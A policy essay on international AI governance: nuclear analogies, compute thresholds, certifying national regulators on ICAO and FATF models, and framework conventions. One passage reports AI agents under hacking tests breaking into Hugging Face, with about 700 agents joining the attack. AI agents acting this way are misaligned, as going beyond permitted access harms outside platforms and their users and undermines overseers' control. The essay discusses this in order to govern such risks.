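Sharing civilian nuclear technology has sometimes contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 1950s the American Atoms for Peace programme spread civilian nuclear technology around the world, and Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) argues that this sped up the proliferation threats that followed. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

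Open models pose a similar but sharper problem. A country that downloads a model can keep sensitive data at home, and the developer cannot cut off its access. For the same reason, the developer cannot monitor or stop misuse, and anyone with the file can retrain the model to weaken its safeguards. The UN panel recognises both the benefits and the risks of this lack of control, which becomes dangerous once models are capable enough. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends releasing models in tiers, with wider release depending on demonstrated safety. That would leave today's weaker models available to developing countries, but a country that had accepted limits in exchange for open models might feel cheated when the best ones stopped being open.

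Access through a foreign data centre is easier to reconcile with restraint, because the provider can watch for misuse and withdraw the service, but it leaves the user dependent on the provider. Some governments have accepted a similar trade-off over nuclear power. In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, the two steps that can yield material for a bomb, and it later built a large nuclear power plant with South Korean help. Iran, by contrast, claims a right to the full fuel cycle, which its mission to the UN in Vienna set out in *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026). AI would probably divide countries in the same way, between those content to use other people's models and those determined to train their own.

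A regional computing centre large enough to adapt models would be too small to train a frontier model today, though improving algorithms will narrow that gap. Some other help does not conflict with limits on AI. The UN panel notes that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, so paying for more data in those languages would make AI both more useful and safer in poor countries. Training local experts to test models would also help with both.

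### Whose consent matters?

The answer depends on which catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent. If the danger comes from training ever more capable systems, the United States and China matter far more than other countries. The UN panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%. An agreement between the two could restrain most frontier development even if no developing country signed it.

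A cap on frontier training would differ greatly from the NPT, which was created largely to stop states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. Under a cap, the countries with the most advanced AI would have to give something up immediately, while most others would only promise not to do something they cannot yet do. That promise will become more valuable as chips spread and training gets cheaper. It is already worth something from countries that could host large data centres for developers trying to escape the limits.

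Misuse is different because a criminal can run a published model almost anywhere. The Advisory Body argues that AI governance must be global to be effective, and this is largely right for misuse. But signing an agreement achieves little if a government has no police or technical staff who can find the people responsible. Help with law enforcement and computer security would reduce the risk more than the government's consent alone.

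If catastrophic risk were their only concern, the frontier powers would have the most reason to make generous offers to India and the Gulf states, and the least reason to pay for electricity and schools in the poorest countries. The case for supporting the poorest countries rests mainly on fairness, development, and their need for help in coping with harms from AI they did not build. An agreement that relied on the self-interest of the United States and China to fund that support would probably leave it underfunded.

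## Which AI risks need binding international rules?

Governments that want such different things from AI will not agree on rules for all of it. The principle of subsidiarity is one way to choose which matters need common rules. It holds that the lowest level of government able to handle a matter should decide it. European Union law uses the principle to determine when the EU may legislate in place of its member states.

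### A test for moving a rule upward

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives four reasons for governing AI internationally: harm crosses borders, firms move to wherever the rules are weakest, some governments lack the capacity to regulate, and incompatible national rules interfere with one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the same four problems but also notes the costs of coordination, including less sovereignty, fewer regulatory experiments and slow negotiations.

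Only some of these problems need binding rules. Once countries settle on a common technical format, hardly anyone gains by abandoning it, so a voluntary standard is usually enough. A government that lacks expertise needs help more than an obligation. A binding rule is worth the loss of sovereignty when governments would be tempted to break a voluntary one. That suggests a stricter test, under which a rule should be binding only if the harm crosses borders, no state can prevent it alone, and each state could gain by having looser rules than its neighbours.

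*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) supports the condition about borders, arguing that coordination can control a harm only if it reaches as far as the harm does. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* illustrates undercutting with merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast.

Loss of control of a frontier system meets all three conditions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack. Agents like these could attack a target in any country. Days after the attack, the EU gained the power to demand access to frontier models, but Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement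 starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. More staff would help the EU enforce its conditions for models sold in Europe, but it still could not supervise a test inside an American or Chinese laboratory. A government that makes its own developers test for longer also gives foreign rivals time to catch up.

An AI-assisted biological attack also meets the conditions, though the temptation to undercut other countries is weaker. An epidemic spreads regardless of where the attacker lives or which country the model came from. No government wants an epidemic, but one might let its developers release models sooner or with weaker safeguards to win customers. Because an attacker also needs the pathogen, requiring companies that make DNA to order to check for dangerous sequences may be more useful than limiting frontier training. That rule would hardly involve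 AI, but it would also need international agreement, since an attacker could order from a country where nobody checks.

Biased hiring software mostly does not need binding international rules. It harms job applicants in the country where the employer uses it, and that country can regulate the employer even if the software comes from abroad. Countries also disagree about what fair hiring means. India reserves a share of public jobs for disadvantaged castes, while France tightly restricts the collection of data on ethnicity. The EU's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk, but in 2026 the EU postponed the rules for such systems to December 2027, partly because technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. If a global treaty had fixed the date, the EU would have had to ask governments outside the EU before changing it.

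Political content is harder to classify. AI-generated propaganda crosses borders easily, and no government can stop foreigners from making it. But what one government calls subversion, another may consider ordinary criticism, so a binding rule would either cover very little or give censors an international mandate. The three conditions are not quite sufficient, because states must also agree on what the harm is.

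Countries can still cooperate on labelling. Since August 2026 the EU has required AI-generated images, video and audio to carry machine-readable marks, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). These marks are far more useful if software everywhere can read them.

### The three-layer design

Stauffacher's paper for ICT4Peace applies similar reasoning to AI as a whole. It proposes binding rules only for the loss of human control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Stauffacher takes this list from a proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, which ICT4Peace and three other organisations launched in Geneva in July 2026.

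Outside the core, states and developers would cooperate voluntarily on technical matters. They would share methods for evaluating models and testing them for weaknesses, report incidents in common formats, document models in standard ways and recognise each other's safety assessments. Stauffacher expects most practical efforts to reduce fragmentation to take place through this cooperation, because incompatible requirements are expensive for everyone. Each state would decide everything else for itself, including deployment rules, online content, where data is stored, government purchasing and industrial strategy. Stauffacher likens this variety to federalism, because governments can learn from each other's results.

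Stauffacher argues to governments that guard their sovereignty that nobody's development suffers from a promise to avoid outcomes that would endanger everyone's development. But a country that hopes to train its own frontier model would face limits it could otherwise ignore, and Stauffacher concedes that this ambition can make a country less willing to accept outside safety rules. Neutrality is a better selling point. The rules would depend on what a system can do, not on who built it, so they would be the same for American, Chinese, European and open models.

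The model for the binding core is bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Countries kept their own supervisors, monetary policy and most financial rules, but agreed on shared standards for the few banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system. They did this through the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors that system. Those banks must hold extra capital, accept tighter supervision and plan for their own orderly failure. Regulators identify them by size and by how connected, complex and hard to replace they are, and then apply some judgement. Stauffacher wants a similar mixture for AI, combining a compute threshold with evidence of what a model can do.

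The analogy supports a narrow scope better than it supports a binding treaty. The Basel Committee's standards have no legal force until governments put them into national law. A large bank also needs each country's permission to operate there, which gives local regulators some power over it, whereas a dangerous model can do harm in countries where its developer does no business. Governments also do not always follow their own plans. When Credit Suisse, one of the banks on the list, failed in 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to its rival UBS instead of using the official wind-down plan.

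### Two other ways to divide the work

Dennis and colleagues sort policy tools rather than dangers, and their results only partly overlap with Stauffacher's. They found strong benefits from international action in five of nine areas: oversight of compute providers, content provenance (records of where an image or text came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management. The benefits were lower or mixed for the other four, which were data privacy, the origin of training data, chip distribution and reducing bias. The Centre for Future Generations, one of the project's partners, concludes in its summary, *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, that governments should handle those four nationally or with less international involvement.

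Both proposals leave privacy and bias largely to national governments. Most of the areas that Dennis and colleagues would internationalise belong in Stauffacher's voluntary layer, which suggests that much useful cooperation doesn't need a treaty. Chip distribution fits less well, because many plans for a binding limit on training depend on knowing where the chips are. States that wanted such a limit would have to cooperate closely in an area where Dennis and colleagues expect only modest benefits.

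Stauffacher says much more about which systems the core would cover than about what their developers would have to do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a conditional AI safety treaty with more specific requirements for developers. They could train models above a compute threshold unless AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, judged the risk unacceptable. The institutes would set the threshold and examine models at intervals during development, with at least some access to their inner workings. They could also require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that risks stay below a set level. If they found the risk unacceptable, signatory states would have to make sure that development paused.

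Some of these tests require security clearance, so each institute might be able to run them only on models from its own country, and the others would have to accept its results. This limits the intrusion on national sovereignty, but it means that American and Chinese officials would each judge their own country's companies.

The tests are also weak evidence. Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The review also cites the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous skills is probably safe in that respect, but may also be safe if it passes. Answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon.

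### Compute thresholds and capability tests

Regulators need a quick way to tell which models an agreement's core binding rules cover. Training compute is a convenient measure because they can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test, and because more compute has tended to produce more capable models.

Proposed training-compute thresholds differ by a factor of a million. For international agreements, *International Agreements on AI Safety* found proposals ranging from 10^21 FLOP (a 1 followed by 21 zeros) to 10^25. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) suggested 10^24 in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. The EU AI Act uses 10^25. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26. It also set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence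 data, because a specialised model can be dangerous without being large. Stauffacher proposes a range of 10^26 to 10^27 to cover only the largest frontier models.

The EU and Stauffacher combine compute with capability in different ways. Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer may rebut this presumption by showing that the model is not dangerous (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The European Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as test results or number of users.

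In the EU, the threshold is only a starting assumption. Stauffacher's core appears to require both enough compute and capability "well beyond the prior state of the art". A model as dangerous as last year's best, but trained with much less compute, could meet neither requirement.

### How fast a threshold wears out

Suppose better algorithms and data halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 5 x 10^25 after one year, 2.5 x 10^25 after two and 1.25 x 10^25 after three. In general, if the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it is 10^26 / r^t after t years. A treaty with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would soon fail to cover models as capable as those it was meant to cover. The EU's lower threshold would still just cover them after three years.

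The training compute needed to reach a given AI capability probably falls by more than half each year. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier development, suggests the fall might be sixtyfold.

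| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Compute needed after three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | Halving example; slow end of Epoch AI's range | 1.25 x 10^25 FLOP |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^23 FLOP |
| 50-fold | Fast end of Epoch AI's range | 8 x 10^20 FLOP |
| 60-fold | MIRI | about 5 x 10^20 FLOP |

Epoch AI's best guess is that after three years the model would need about a third of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Roughly a hundred Nvidia H100 chips could supply that in a month.

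The exact figures deserve little weight. Epoch AI collected estimates ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and these mostly leave out improvements made after the main stage of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless reading of its data could produce a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a single year.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on what the estimates measure. It attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to a new model design and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help large training runs much more than small ones. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the newer design was 6.3 times as efficient as the old at 10^15 FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 x 10^16. If this pattern holds, someone training far below the threshold benefits less than the headline rates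 imply, and a treaty that stopped training runs from growing might also slow the erosion of the threshold. However, a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Large models that a treaty permitted under supervision could therefore be used to train models below the threshold.

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that if this erosion continued, governments would have to lower the threshold and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. The approach would fail if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. Models can also become more capable by running for longer after training, and a training threshold does not count that computation. Barnett thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on AI research as well.

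In Europe, by contrast, France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to spare local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, but the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold.

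These pressures conflict because people want the threshold to serve two purposes. It has to rise to cover only the leading models, but fall to keep covering a particular dangerous capability. Regular reviews can't resolve this unless the parties have decided which purpose matters more. A treaty on catastrophic risks should prioritize covering the dangerous capability and use compute mainly to choose which models to test.

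### Objections to a narrow core

Governments may disagree on what counts as catastrophic. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that President Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax", while the EU has backed a Finnish and Norwegian initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. A speaker at a United Nations meeting warned that the countries with the most computing power have more influence over which risks are measured.

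Stauffacher would have the UN's scientific panel review the threshold on a fixed schedule. If its revisions bound states automatically, the panel would become a small supranational body. Governments could instead treat the revisions as advice and keep the final decision, though this would cause some delay. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* notes that top American and Chinese scientists already support red lines against autonomous replication, cyberattacks and help with weapons development. If negotiators wrote outcomes like these into the treaty, each state would consent to the list when it joined, and experts would judge only how close a given model came to those outcomes.

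Military AI is a more serious gap. Trager and colleagues confine their proposal to civilian AI, and the EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. A government could avoid civilian rules by moving its training runs to a military site. This weakens the usual defence of these exclusions, which is that private companies train most frontier models, so civilian rules cover them before any army uses them. Barnett adds that states may refuse to let others track chips in sensitive military data centres, even if they are hiding nothing.

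The conditional treaty would "ideally" cover military models. Stauffacher includes military misuse in the core but admits that the design assumes civilian, identifiable infrastructure. Attacks on commercial data centres have already weakened that assumption, and he proposes separate talks on how the laws of war apply to such infrastructure. A treaty could probably still work if it left the military *use* of AI to those talks, but if it exempted military *training*, any state with a large enough army could ignore the limit.

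Governments may also fear that a narrow agreement will expand. The EU's duties for the most advanced models already cover harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which are far more contested than biological weapons. Stauffacher proposes tying the threshold to a fixed list of extreme risks and resisting additions. That would stop governments from adding new subjects, but they could still add more intrusive controls on the subjects already listed. If dangerous models become cheap to train, even a treaty that covers only loss of control may have to apply to small data centres and research laboratories. States would do better to agree in advance on how to extend the controls than to promise never to extend them.

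The most common complaint about limiting binding rules to catastrophic risks is that this omits the harms most people face. Diplomatic Courier's *Avoiding an AI race that nobody wins* argues that bias is already hurting people and that reducing it requires global cooperation. One reply is that a narrow set of binding rules does not stop anyone from regulating bias, and that other treaties can deal with other harms. For example, the Council of Europe adopted a binding convention on AI, human rights and democracy in 2024. Shared tests for bias would also fit easily into the voluntary part of an agreement.

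This reply works well for countries with capable regulators. But fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to the same UN speaker, and where a country lacks the staff to enforce a law, national discretion may not protect people at all. The core also leaves out some future harms. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* argues that advanced AI could bring poorer countries economic hardship, more damaging wars, lasting authoritarian rule, manipulation, cultural subordination, and systems that do not act on human values. Stauffacher's core would address the last of these and part of the danger from war. The offer of access to AI is meant to make up for some of the rest, but it would do little for people whose own government used the technology to repress them.

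## Can states enforce shared standards through their own laws?

Someone has to apply even a short list of binding rules to companies. Under national implementation, each state does this itself, so no foreign official gives orders to a developer. But every other party then has to rely on officials it doesn't control. The more ambitious designs try to check those officials without replacing them.

### How a treaty reaches a company

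If governments agree that developers must test their largest models for help with biological weapons before releasing them, the agreement binds only the governments. In Britain, for example, a treaty creates no legal duty for a company until Parliament passes a law. Each state therefore writes the test into its own law, with a penalty for developers that don't comply, and gives a regulator the power to demand the results, ask for more tests and block a release. A developer that disagrees with the regulator can challenge the decision in domestic courts.

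A state that applies a shared standard through its own law and regulator could do so badly without anyone abroad noticing, so outsiders review its system. They compare the law with the standard, question the regulator and read a sample of its case files. If the state fails the review, it faces a consequence, such as other states restricting trade with it until it fixes the problem.

A state that enforces a shared standard through its own laws gives up little freedom to decide for itself if it helped write the standard and can choose its own method, such as licences or liability. It also keeps most of its secrets, because the reviewers examine the regulator, not the models.

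### Certifying states instead of firms

The 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues for jurisdictional certification is the most detailed plan of this kind for AI. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and certify the countries that met them. It would check that a country had passed the necessary laws and that its regulator could enforce them.

In one proposal, national regulators would issue three kinds of licence. The first would cover each model above the compute threshold, and the developer would have to describe the data, training methods and hardware in advance. The second would cover the company training such models and would depend on its security and past conduct. The third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers. A country without a capable regulator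 could ask the organization to monitor its companies, but would still impose any penalties itself.

The main reason to certify states is to protect developers' secrets. A national regulator stands between the leading developers and international officials, who might pass on what they learned. This protection is incomplete because good standards can depend on secrets. If an American company found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, the compute threshold should fall, but the United States would be reluctant to explain why. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a stricter standard without giving its reasons, although they expect other governments to find this less persuasive.

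Member states would enforce the standards through their own trade laws, banning imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to sell those states chips and other inputs. The organization could strengthen enforcement by requiring every certified state to apply the bans. Normally, each country hopes another will bear the cost of punishing a cheat. Under this rule, a state that failed to punish would risk its own certification, so governments would have to coordinate to avoid enforcement rather than to carry it out. The weakness is that the departure of one or two large markets could set off a cascade of exits.

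The import ban is the least convincing part. A customs officer cannot tell which model was used to design a washing machine or write its software, and a company can modify an open model until its origin is hard to trace. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products. A ban would work better on AI services that a foreign company sells openly. Trager and colleagues also think that trade restrictions could survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization, which would consider the importance of the goal, how much the measure contributed to it, how far it restricted trade and whether a milder measure was available. A ban that customs officers could not apply would do badly on the test of contribution to the goal.

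### What has become of the idea

As of December 2026, no international body certifies states' AI rules. Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to agree on milestones and settle the structure of such a body within six months. The Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 produced a declaration but did not create the body.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a version of this idea that relies on hardware. An international agency would certify national regulation of frontier AI, and states without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips. This would be easier to police than a ban on goods that contain AI, since many steps in making those chips each depend on only one to three companies worldwide.

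Independent auditors can certify that a company manages AI in line with an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (*Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). The think tank CEPA reported in 2026 that companies were turning to such standards because governments had not given them clear rules. A certificate may reassure a customer, but a foreign government cannot learn from it whether the company's home state would stop a dangerous model.

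### Aviation audits

Trager and colleagues borrow much of their design from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets minimum safety standards. Its auditors examine how each state supervises its airlines, airports and air traffic control, and it publishes the results. Member states can ground airlines, which ICAO itself cannot do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether other countries meet ICAO standards, and if a country doesn't, the FAA can keep its airlines out of the United States.

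In practice the FAA usually applies a milder penalty. When it downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but not add new ones. Staying downgraded was expensive, and Mexico amended its aviation law without being ordered to. The FAA restored the rating in September 2023.

China uses ICAO standards in a similar way. Under its civil aviation law, it recognises foreign crew licences only if the issuing country's requirements were at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. The Chinese government therefore already accepts that access to a market can depend on how well another state regulates, at least where China helped to write the standard and applies it to everyone.

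Flying has become far safer under this system. Accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. But this is weak evidence that the audits work, because ICAO began them only in the 1990s, and better engines, navigation and training would have reduced accidents anyway.

ICAO also helps countries that fail its audits. After a 2016 audit found a serious problem in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials, and the country fixed it. An AI certifier would need a similar programme, since many governments could pass a law on frontier AI long before they could staff a regulator.

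### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a closer model for AI in one respect, because it judges how states control private companies whose activities cross borders. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no founding treaty and cannot fine anyone, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

Evaluators, mostly officials from other governments, check whether each country's laws meet FATF's 40 recommendations and use 11 outcomes to judge whether its system works in practice. A country with serious weaknesses that promises to fix them by agreed dates goes on the "grey list" for closer monitoring. Countries that don't cooperate go on the black list. FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to apply extra checks to dealings with Myanmar.

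On 30 October 2026 FATF removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from its grey list, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). It also warned Vietnam about slow reform, as Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported for Reuters. Algeria and Namibia had left the list in June after evaluators visited to check their progress, as FATF (2026) announced.

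The grey list seems to change laws. U4 Helpdesk's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2023) concludes that grey-listing has driven successful reforms. Kenya, which FATF grey-listed in February 2010, passed an anti-terrorism law in October 2012, four months after a further warning. Compliance with FATF's 40 recommendations across all countries rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, according to FATF figures that Trager and colleagues cite. Passing laws is the easier part of FATF's evaluations, however, and the new round, which began in late 2025, gives more weight to whether the rules work.

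Governments respond partly because they fear losing foreign money. The list restricts no transactions, but *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) argues that banks and investors treat it as information about risk and may withdraw. Studies disagree about the size of this effect. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Among the earlier work it reviews, a study of 38 tax havens found little systematic effect, while an analysis of bank messages found 7% to 10% fewer payments arriving in listed countries. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) called the evidence for market pressure "mixed at best".

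More recently, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimated the fall in inflows at 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Their estimate is lower partly because they try to separate the effect of the listing from adjustments that banks made during the evaluation. They also found that only 40% to 70% of the loss reversed after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. Listing therefore probably does reduce inflows, but by less than the largest estimate.

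Lagarda and Verastegui do not claim that money laundering fell. The same gap would matter a great deal for AI, because a certifier could get dozens of laws changed and still have no evidence that the largest training runs had become safer.

### What a certifier would find in late 2026

A certifier starting work now would find a good deal of AI law, but little of it would match the 2023 proposal. The table compares the most important jurisdictions.

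| Jurisdiction | Main rules for advanced models | What a certifier would question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. The European Commission can test models and impose fines. | Whether a small staff can check the work of the largest companies |
| United States, federal | No general law on frontier AI. A government centre tests models by agreement with developers. | Whether a developer could simply refuse |
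| California | Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. | Whether publishing a plan makes a developer safer, and whether the law will survive federal opposition |
| China | Companies must follow rules on generative AI services, labelling, human-like chatbots and agents. | Whether any rule covers a model that its developer never offers to the public |

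None of these jurisdictions requires a government licence before a large training run. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt research that does not provide a service to the public, so they would not cover a dangerous model that stayed inside a laboratory.

The United States poses a particular problem for a scheme that certifies whole countries, because binding US rules on frontier AI come from states such as California. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. An American negotiator could promise national implementation only if Congress acted or the federal government accepted state rules it has tried to remove.

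The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries on 22 measures, using public information up to the end of August 2026. More than half had fairly stable arrangements for laws, policies and ethical rules. Only six had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and only five for controlling how companies deploy risky systems. The conference is based in China, and one of the report's two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also worked on the 2023 certification proposal.

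Public documents are better evidence that a law exists than that anyone enforces it, so this method may score governments too highly. Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income, and these scored higher overall, so the gaps would probably be wider in a globally representative sample.

### AI safety institutes

National AI safety institutes could supply some of the missing expertise. Britain's institute has published research on more than 30 frontier systems. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has completed more than 40 evaluations and agreed in May 2026 to test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the certification company AI CERTs. Some developers still refuse to share their models' weights, the internal numbers that training produces.

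The institutes also work together through an international network, which has replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science" and has run joint tests of AI agents. In February 2026 the network published points of agreement on how to carry out automated evaluations. This technical work is slow, but national implementation depends on it. If two institutes test the same model in the same way and get the same result, each has some reason to believe the other's findings about models it cannot access itself.

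China was not among the network's founders, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* names five Chinese organisations that do similar work, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A certification scheme would need at least one of these organisations to compare methods regularly with its American counterpart. It would also need governments to turn test results into decisions, because an institute that tests models by invitation cannot stop a release.

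### Friendly regulators and paper laws

A government can copy another country's statute in weeks, but building a good testing team takes years. Lancaster University's *Strengthening Nigeria's anti-money laundering framework* (2025), which draws on interviews with Nigerian lawyers, found that FATF grey-listing caused superficial compliance instead of meaningful reform. An AI certifier would have to look past the text of the law, which is easier for FATF's evaluators because they can count prosecutions and seized assets. If an AI regulator has never blocked a release, the companies it supervises may be careful, or it may be doing nothing, and its files might not show which. Reviewers could repeat its tests on models already on the market, which would reveal poor work without exposing many secrets.

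Even an expert regulator can become too close to an important national company. The FAA allowed Boeing employees to do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. ICAO's audits of American oversight had not prevented the failure. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. Countries outside the United States protected their passengers because they could judge the risk themselves and close their airspace.

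Closing a market would protect a country much less from a bad AI model than from a bad aircraft, because the model can do harm from abroad. Governments are also more tempted to go easy on a national champion in AI, since both the American and Chinese governments see leadership in the field as a source of military and economic power. These differences make outside review more necessary for frontier AI than for aircraft, but also make governments less likely to allow it.

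### States as judges of their own armies

The 2023 proposal covers only civilian AI. Civil aviation rules also leave out military aircraft, which does little harm because an unsafe fighter jet does not make airliners less safe. But a military laboratory that lost control of a frontier model could endanger everyone, including the countries that had carefully licensed their own companies.

A state could apply the civilian standard to its armed forces and appoint a separate regulator with security clearance. Britain, for example, has a nuclear safety regulator inside its Ministry of Defence. Applying the standard this way would probably reduce accidents, since generals do not want to lose control of their systems either. But it would give a rival almost no assurance, because the same government would own the project, employ the regulator and decide what to publish. Certification can support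 limits on companies, but a limit on AI training by the military would need some other form of verification.

### Is the grey list coercive?

A grey-listed country is formally free to ignore FATF, but its government may not feel free if banks are leaving. The lists have also fallen heavily on poor countries. RUSI's *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing* counted 12 Sub-Saharan African states among the 21 on the grey list in early 2024, and argued for more attention to countries that matter to the global financial system. FATF changed its criteria later that year to protect smaller economies. The list is not only for poor countries, as the presence of Monaco and Bulgaria until October 2026 shows, but FATF has never grey-listed a G7 member.

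External pressure can also give governments an excuse to act against their critics. Just Security describes grey-listed states that restricted charities, either because they feared failing their next review or as a pretext for repression. In February 2025, Burkina Faso suspended all non-governmental organisations operating without state authorisation. An AI standard that required "secure" models might give a government a similar excuse to control what chatbots say, unless the standard defined the required tests narrowly.

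By the definition used here, national implementation can impose a much higher sovereignty cost on a weak state than its legal form suggests. An import ban would be more coercive than the grey list because governments would order it themselves, whereas the grey list leaves banks to react. Even if the parties had agreed to the ban in advance, countries that joined only to keep access to the American or Chinese market could complain that they had little choice.

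The scheme would also need a certifier willing to fail the United States or China. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. This would make the two countries more likely to join, but it would also give them a say over the body that judged them. If the certifier could fail Kenya but not the United States or China, most of the burden would fall on countries that train no frontier models.

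## How would a framework convention with optional protocols work?

Certification doesn't work if the strongest states refuse to accept a failing result, and they may never sign a treaty that binds them from the start. With a framework convention, governments postpone this problem by first agreeing on a general treaty that almost all of them can accept and leaving the demanding parts to optional protocols.

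### What each step binds a state to

Villalobos and Maas find that most framework conventions contain three kinds of clause. The first states the convention's aims. The second sets broad commitments, such as adopting policies that serve those aims. These commitments are legally binding, but they are usually so vague that a state can hardly break them. The third creates a conference of the parties, where members meet regularly, and a secretariat to handle administration.

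The convention also sets out how members make protocols. Under the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, the secretariat must send out a draft protocol at least six months before the meeting where members consider it. Adopting the draft only settles the text. Each government then decides whether to ratify, and a state that does not ratify has no duties under the protocol, even if it helped write the text.

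Suppose an AI convention had one protocol on reporting incidents and another that capped training compute. India could join the convention and the incident protocol but refuse the cap. It would still vote at the main conference, but normally only the states bound by the cap could vote to change the cap. The United States took a similar position on climate when it ratified the climate convention in 1992. In 1998 it signed the Kyoto Protocol, which limited rich countries' emissions, but it never ratified the protocol.

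Most protocols are open only to members of the parent convention, but some admit other states. In 2002 the United States joined two optional protocols to the Convention on the Rights of the Child, one on child soldiers and one on the sale of children, without ratifying the convention. An AI protocol open to non-members might suit a government that would accept a narrow limit on dangerous systems but rejected a general treaty on AI.

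### The case for an AI convention

The alternative is what Villalobos and Maas call the piecemeal approach, in which each treaty deals with one subject and sets up no institutions or procedures for later ones. In 2024, they expected this approach to produce two rival groups. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, with duties loose enough to protect their lead in AI. Developing countries might then form their own group, perhaps led by China, with more emphasis on sharing benefits and stricter measures against risk. A single convention with vague duties on both safety and benefit sharing could keep everyone in one system.

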